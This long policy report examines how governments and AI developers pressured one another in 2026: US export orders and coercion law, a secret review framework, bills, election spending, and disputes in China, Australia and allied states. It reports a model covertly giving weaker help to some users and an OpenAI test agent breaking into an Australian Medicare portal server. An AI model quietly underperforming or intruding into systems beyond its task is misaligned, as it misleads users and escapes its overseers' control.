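*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with real power, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would be unlawful if true, because officials may not coerce a private company to punish or suppress views they dislike.

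Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take an official's words as a threat. They consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Even a company with a strong case may receive little compensation. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

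By these tests, the request to OpenAI is a borderline case. Lutnick, who took part in the discussions, had used his export powers against a competitor less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's managers would have known this. But no public account describes an explicit threat. OpenAI had begun working with the government on the release before the order against Anthropic, expected that it might have to stagger the launch, and called its decision voluntary.

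Kessler was more explicit in July. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies had learned his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when a developer ignores the route in Trump's executive order. His answer went beyond a request, because it named a penalty for declining a voluntary programme.

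That still may not make the pressure unlawful. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and no court has settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. The officials' stated aim was to prevent cyberattacks, which is different from silencing an opinion. Regulators may also warn companies that they will enforce the law. Whether the pressure was lawful could therefore depend on whether export law covers remote access to a model, because if it doesn't, Kessler was threatening companies with a power his bureau lacked.

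Informal government limits on a model's release can last a long time, and a court may never rule on whether they are lawful. A developer that complies usually wants the government's goodwill more than a legal precedent. Customers who lost access and sued would have to show that the government caused their loss. The social media users who sued over official pressure in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed to show this.

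### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it refused to publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to it.

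Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meeting or spoke to someone who did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the meeting said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers hand over a version that is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies examine it for up to 30 days in a highly secure setting, while the developer's employees have limited access. Limiting employees' access could slow a company's research, but it would also address the risks of a company using a model internally before selling it, which many earlier proposals ignored.

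Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers a delay but also exempts the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some American open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the White House to publish the framework's text.

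The administration has a good reason to keep its classified test of cyber abilities secret. Publishing the test would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the procedure. The government could disclose who reviews a model, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can contest a finding without revealing anything about hacking. The framework is not classified under the June order. A White House official gave no reason for withholding it, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

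Critics with very different politics have made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. The June order has no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues suggest that a company might still feel obliged to take part, because it could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or selection as a trusted partner if it declines.

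The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers have released several frontier models since August. Because the government does not publish its thresholds or findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether officials asked for changes. Developers may also delay models for their own reasons. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests.

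The most recent public commitments concern the companies' internal controls. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary AI accord with the administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House published these dates, so outsiders can check whether the companies meet them.

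### Three bills that would put release decisions into law

Two days before Lutnick's letter of 12 June, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers he wanted the tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Trump's executive order of 2 June covers only cyber abilities.

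*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous frontier models. All three would also set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and establish tests for frontier models. States could keep their own stronger laws. None of the proposals had passed by early December.

| Proposal | Backing | Main difference from the others | Likely effect on a launch such as Fable 5 |
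|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a Republican co-sponsor | No binding federal safety standards | Officials could block the model, but the developer would have no fixed standard to meet beforehand |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Approval required before the release of an advanced model | The developer could not start selling until the regulator agreed |
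| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm a model does to third parties through unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could raise a weakness before launch, and the developer might have to pay for some kinds of harm afterwards |

The FRONTIER Act would change current practice the least. Trahan told Nolan's newsletter that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would shift influence away from the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the current framework covers. But the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, restricted Fable and Mythos by private letter. How open the oversight is would depend more on the procedures Congress requires than on which department is in charge.

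Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that Trump's order disclaims. It would burden developers most at launch, and a slow regulator could delay them by months while competitors abroad kept selling. It would also give them a formal decision with an official's name on it, which they lack now. OpenAI could hardly have appealed in June against a request that the White House says was never binding.

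The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would put evaluators inside companies, where they would learn about a weakness long before a partner such as Amazon reported it, and this could make emergency orders rarer. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful even where the evaluators missed something. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

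Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His bureau's experience in June counts against this view, because without a settled procedure, officials had to choose between a request and a shutdown. But a new law would add to the government's powers without necessarily removing any. Unless Congress also restricted the use of "is informed" letters for AI models, a commerce secretary who found the new procedure too slow could send another letter.

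## What developers do to resist, influence or provoke governments

Developers also try to shape what officials and Congress do. They refuse requests, sue, publish criticism, lobby and pay for election advertising, and they sometimes escalate, as governments do.

### Refusals, lawsuits and essays

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept its two limits on Claude's use, but it lost military work, and its lawsuits undid only the broadest penalties. Refusing to withdraw Fable 5 cost Anthropic more than complying cost OpenAI, because Anthropic lost all sales of the model for 18 days while OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.6 to approved companies.

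Amodei's public criticism has influenced his competitors more visibly than the government. On 12 September he called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that later that month Trump presented a voluntary accord encouraging companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Amodei's idea had apparently reached the White House, but Trump rejected the reasoning behind it, telling the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax".

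Criticism is also risky, because the Pentagon counted Anthropic's statements to the press against the company in its risk assessment. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has taken the opposite approach. According to the Business Times opinion column *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, he befriended Trump, dissuaded him from regulating AI and adopted the word "superintelligence" as soon as Trump said he preferred it. This approach costs less than a lawsuit, but it makes the company dependent on one politician's favour.

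### The silent limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one passage, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier language models. But Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology came with a visible notice. Anthropic expected the silent limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

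Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He said the frontier would therefore keep advancing and one company would gain power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify a monopoly.

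Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fable would now visibly hand such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid customers from building competing AI systems with Claude. It also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

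The episode gave governments a reason to distrust Anthropic. Pentagon officials had already feared that the company might train its own preferences into Claude in ways that testing would miss, and it had now admitted making a model quietly underperform for some users. Ferren warns that allies will not adopt a model if its developer can silently weaken it. But Anthropic disclosed the practice on the day of release, and the limits were unrelated to military work. The Commerce Department issued its export order two days after the apology, but officials justified it by Fable's weak safeguards and the danger of the models spreading, so there is little reason to think the silent limits provoked it.

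Developers can also keep information from governments and evaluators. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal in June. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says other staff now fear such contact. If so, evaluators will find it harder to learn where the problems are.

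### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and copied a strategy the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the group, but the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

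Anthropic gave company money to the other side, pledging $20 million to Public First in February. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which is part of the Public First network. Meta concentrated on state politics and put $65 million into two committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

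The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
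| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him; he lost |

Few of the advertisements were about AI; one praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The spending could still send politicians a message about AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI. Bores was the clearest target because he had written New York's AI safety law.

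His defeat cost the winners future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost. In Florida it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First won a smaller share of its races and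 lost the Bores contest despite spending almost twice as much, but it helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

The money may have provoked the politicians it was supposed to restrain. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and many Democrats campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Senator Ed Markey promising so many subpoenas that the companies would have to plant new forests. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan a wave of AI bills, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cites Reuters.

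### State laws and federal preemption

Developers have disagreed over state laws since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of major models to submit safety testing plans and include a way to shut the models down. The Daily Upside's *The US Government is Ready to Regulate AI* lists Anthropic and Elon Musk among the bill's supporters and OpenAI, Google and Meta among its opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

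Anthropic then backed narrower laws that made developers disclose more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

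OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI. Leading the Future and the Trump administration support preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes broad preemption and wants any federal law to set a minimum standard.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned supporters of regulation that no bill can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But a bill to preempt state laws would need 60 votes too, so the state laws survive if Congress does nothing. The California and New York laws are probably the most lasting result of any developer's lobbying so far, although both states might have passed them without Anthropic's lobbying.

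### How rivals undercut and support each other

A company's refusal has less effect when the government can buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon did from OpenAI. A rival can also raise concerns about a company's product, as Amazon reportedly did over Fable 5. Companies may be better than officials at finding flaws in each other's models, but they also gain from making those flaws sound serious. Fladgate describes a proposal by Musk that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would create the same conflict of interest.

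Support between rivals has mostly carried little risk for the companies. The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic in court acted only in a personal capacity. OpenAI's staff took more of a risk when they objected to their own president's donations, and they got a result. Among the leading companies, Meta has openly refused to join in. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

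Antitrust law also discourages rivals from acting together, because an agreement to slow development could look like a cartel. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

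### The proposed testing body

In July, a month after the Fable order, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

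The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

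Amodei instead wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power from the start to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering something closer to Hassabis's plan, under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start a body themselves, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. This version would be quicker to set up but would have no legal power.

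FINRA's record suggests that an industry body can enforce its rules weakly even under government oversight. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes. SLCG found that FINRA labelled no brokerage as high-risk in the first year it could, although SLCG identified at least 13 that deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. An AI body with only a few members would depend even more on each of them for money.

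### Safety or regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its interests. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing it since October 2025. In July 2026 he saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. Freedom Bunker quotes him arguing that the "self-regulating" label hid a new government agency, that models would wait in line for approval, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". The article itself adds that an expensive process could keep smaller companies out of the market.

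In a September post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without a new law or an antitrust exemption because they already led the field. Amodei partly answered him in November by announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone lets others catch up, and Google's Gemini 4 models, released that autumn, made it harder to argue that only two companies were at the frontier.

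Some people who do not oppose regulation also suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic's silent limits on Fable had also hindered people building competing models.

Sacks's most specific evidence is his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want a law to cover models trained with 10^25 or more operations. He argues that this threshold would apply to small companies that only adapt an existing open-weight model. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim and likewise suggests that Anthropic wants to eliminate competitors. A low threshold without an exemption for companies that only adapt models would support Sacks's charge.

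Anthropic replies that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers. It also backed SB 1047 in 2024, before it had its current lead, so protecting that lead cannot fully explain its position. Its critics have commercial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, and Nvidia would sell more chips if Anthropic had more competitors. A law can reduce danger and still burden rivals, so its details are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. For example, the charge of capture would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied to shield approved models from lawsuits.

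Another dispute is over who tests the models. Sacks says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, makes the same charge against the whole field of AI safety. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to anger a company that funds it. A government could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a general levy on developers.

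Supporters of formal testing say that published rules would replace arbitrary orders. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until a standard existed. Within two weeks, they lifted both companies' restrictions without publishing one, which disproves his prediction but supports his complaint. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, favour a new expert agency created by Congress.

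Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions before the Fable order, so his request was not a response to it, though he had already been through the Pentagon dispute.

Sacks is right that formal testing could be slower. A full 30-day review would last longer than the restrictions on either Fable or GPT-5.6 did, though a developer could plan for it. Testing would make the government's behaviour more predictable only if a law also limited officials' other powers or gave companies a quick appeal. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and developers challenge the decision in federal court. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could offer neither protection, because a private organisation cannot stop the Commerce Department from issuing an order.

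## How other governments and AI developers treat each other

The American disputes were between a government and domestic companies that could sue it, lobby it and spend money on elections. Chinese developers also answer to their home government, but they have far fewer ways to resist it. Most other governments deal mainly with foreign developers, and a government's influence over those companies depends on what they want from its country.

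### China

In November 2020, the Chinese state showed technology companies how far it would go when it halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group that would have raised more than $34 billion. Days earlier, in October, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, had criticised financial regulators in a speech. The authorities had a serious reason to intervene, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. In April 2021, regulators ordered Ant to restructure under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023. That July, regulators fined the group about $1 billion and said most of the problems were fixed, which left Ant with its business and more predictable supervision.

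The closest AI case is Manus, a company whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding. It moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon began reviewing the deal for possible breaches of export control and technology transfer laws, and the Financial Times reported in March that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. On 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

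Meta insisted the deal was legal, but Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus warned some users might lose data. The state gave neither company any visible compensation. According to Small, the order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped moving to Singapore would keep both Beijing and Washington out of their business. Even the state-owned China Daily called such a reversal rare in Zhang's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

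Informal pressure in China is harder to trace. Press reports in early 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to travel to the United States, and that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had handed in their passports. Officials reportedly feared that staff would reveal secrets or be detained by foreign governments. The officials published no rule, so the restrictions have no clear end date.

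Chinese authorities have put pressure on companies over which chips they buy, but have also made concessions to them. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Local governments then reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly approved some purchases of a better Nvidia chip, so it had not committed to a complete ban.

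The Chinese state also owns shares in technology companies. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local state funds have since invested in AI developers such as Zhipu. The companies get capital and some political protection, and officials get a say in decisions without issuing an order.

Open conflict between the government and AI developers is rarer in China than in the United States, but that is poor evidence of better relations, because a Chinese developer that objects to an official request is unlikely to publish its refusal or win in court. Chinese officials also share some of the US government's fears about technology reaching a rival. 聯合新聞網's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* cites a Reuters report that they are considering limits on foreign use of China's frontier models.

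### Australia and the Medicare breach

In December 2025 Australia dropped its plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes a policy that relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute with no legal powers. In July 2026, however, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to put national AI standards into law. He did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website the month before.

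Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released by the government. Early on 19 June, an agent was researching medical spending in an internal OpenAI test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it found a way to run instructions on the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

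OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, using a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours after that, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September without mentioning the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

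Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts, but should have given notice sooner. In Scholz's terms, detection took 83 days and depended on the company reporting itself. A government that relies on self-reporting has to punish late reports without giving companies more reason not to report at all.

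Albanese complained to Altman and set up a taskforce, which considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The police said they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said that no one should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests that officials saw a gap in the law when a company doesn't intend what its agent does.

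On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It plans to introduce the standards in parliament in 2027.

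In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report proposes barring regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. This protection addresses the problem of detecting breaches, because a company that expects a fine for every disclosure may stop looking for them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of the report's 46 recommendations changes the law yet.

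OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Reporting would be a small burden for them, and both were waiting for approval of large Australian data centres where they had agreed to buy most of the computing power. But the government had refused to let AI companies bypass its copyright law, so both companies still had to negotiate with rights holders before training on Australian work.

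Australia's threats have limits. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes American anger over earlier Australian rules for technology companies, including a ban on social media for children under 16. The government also wants developers to train models in Australia, expecting this to bring "access and influence". If developers dislike its conditions, they can train elsewhere, and the government loses that access. The committee suggested that developers training abroad could satisfy the rules through the international network of AI safety institutes, but by then Britain's institute was struggling to get access.

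### Grok and other disputes over harm

In January 2026 users of X, a social network then owned by xAI, were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. X first limited image generation to paying users, a response the British government called insulting. On 12 January the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. Under the Online Safety Act it can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Two days later X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

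It is hard to say how much of the concession was due to Ofcom, because X also faced public disgust and action by several other governments. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, which shows that a state with no frontier developers and limited influence over xAI can still deny the company a market.

Canada relied on the threat of a new law in its dispute with OpenAI. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Ministers summoned the company and warned that they would legislate if it did not change its practices. OpenAI soon promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact for Canadian officers. As in Australia, the demand followed a harm that had angered the public, and the company could meet it easily.

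### Allies and the American export order

The June export order cut America's allies off from something they could not produce themselves. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in services such as energy, water and health.

Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that the European Commission called security a shared problem and said measures should not discriminate against partners. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days after the order, delegates asked Lutnick about exemptions for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if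 Washington could switch it off at any moment.

His warning threatened American companies' sales, which were probably the allies' best source of influence. But the threat would take years to carry out because European customers had no equivalent model to switch to. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* compares Anthropic with Mistral, the leading French developer, which was seeking a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's.

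The developers broadly agreed with the allies. Dario Amodei urged the leaders not to let AI divide them, and he and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but no binding commitments followed. Despite Carney's warning about relying on American models, his government was seeking closer ties with Washington.

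The summit ended without an agreement on access. Allied complaints may have helped end the order two weeks later, but there is little public evidence that they did.

Access narrowed again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. For the first time, it did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the United States had asked for this, though nobody had confirmed it. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American testing was finished. If so, Britain was losing access though it had done nothing to provoke either company. The institute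 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, but it relied on developers' cooperation and could not require them to share the next model.

### Attempts to reduce dependence

The June order prompted Britain to urgently review the risks of losing access to frontier AI, according to The National's *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* (2026). Britain also has a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies and has committed £1.1 billion to AI hardware and computing. In June, the European Commission proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, along with plans for very large computing centres.

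Much of this effort began before the order. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects for national AI capability in 67 countries and the EU by mid-2026, 聯合新聞網 reports. Forty-one were new that year, but few of those can have been a response to the order, because the count ended less than three weeks after it. The projects also leave governments dependent on American hardware. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, found in August that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92 percent of these national language models.

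### What each government can threaten

| Government | Main threat | What weakens it | Result in these disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Blocked deals, travel limits, pressure on purchases | Damage to its own AI industry | Meta gave up Manus |
| Australia | Planned fines, data-centre approvals, copyright law | American retaliation; its wish to attract AI training | An apology and support for mandatory reporting |
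| Britain | Fines and blocking of harmful services | No power to obtain an unreleased foreign model | Limits on Grok; lost access to Mythos 5.1 before release |
| European Union | Fines and exclusion from a large market | Reliance on American models | An investigation of Grok; no agreement on access at the G7 |
| Canada | New legislation | Reliance on American models | OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police |

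Governments outside the United States and China had more success getting developers to stop or report something than getting them to supply something. They can fine a foreign company or block its product, but they can't force it to supply a model it has decided not to offer abroad. Blocking American AI to protest losing access to it would reduce their access further.

Governments with little power over AI developers did not always make modest demands. Australia's demands grew quickly in 2026 even though it had gained no new power over OpenAI. On access, where the allies had less to threaten with, they asked for exemptions and accepted a summit without a deal. This was not restraint, because they had no effective power that they could have chosen not to use. China did have such power and used it on Manus even after the company had left the country.

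## Have relations become more adversarial?

Relations between American authorities and AI developers became more adversarial in 2026. The harshest measures came between late February and mid-June, and all affected Anthropic. Since July, the measures have been milder but have affected more companies, especially OpenAI. Cooperation also grew over the same months, so looking only at the hostile acts would be misleading.

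### Scoring the acts

The table below covers the main public acts from July 2023 to early December 2026. The scores work as follows:

- −1: criticism, a warning, a refusal, or a request or demand without a stated penalty
- −2: an ultimatum, an investigation, a lawsuit or a binding demand for information
- −3: a measure that stops a company's sales or government work
- +1: conciliatory words or an offer
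- +2: an agreement, or the removal of a rule
- +3: a contract, or the end of a −3 measure

The "first mover" is the side that began the exchange, which may not be the side that took a given action. Anthropic's lawsuit was hostile, for example, but the Pentagon was the first mover because it started that dispute by asking for new contract terms. Accidents and product launches do not count as moves. The table omits state AI laws and election spending because developers took opposite sides on both.

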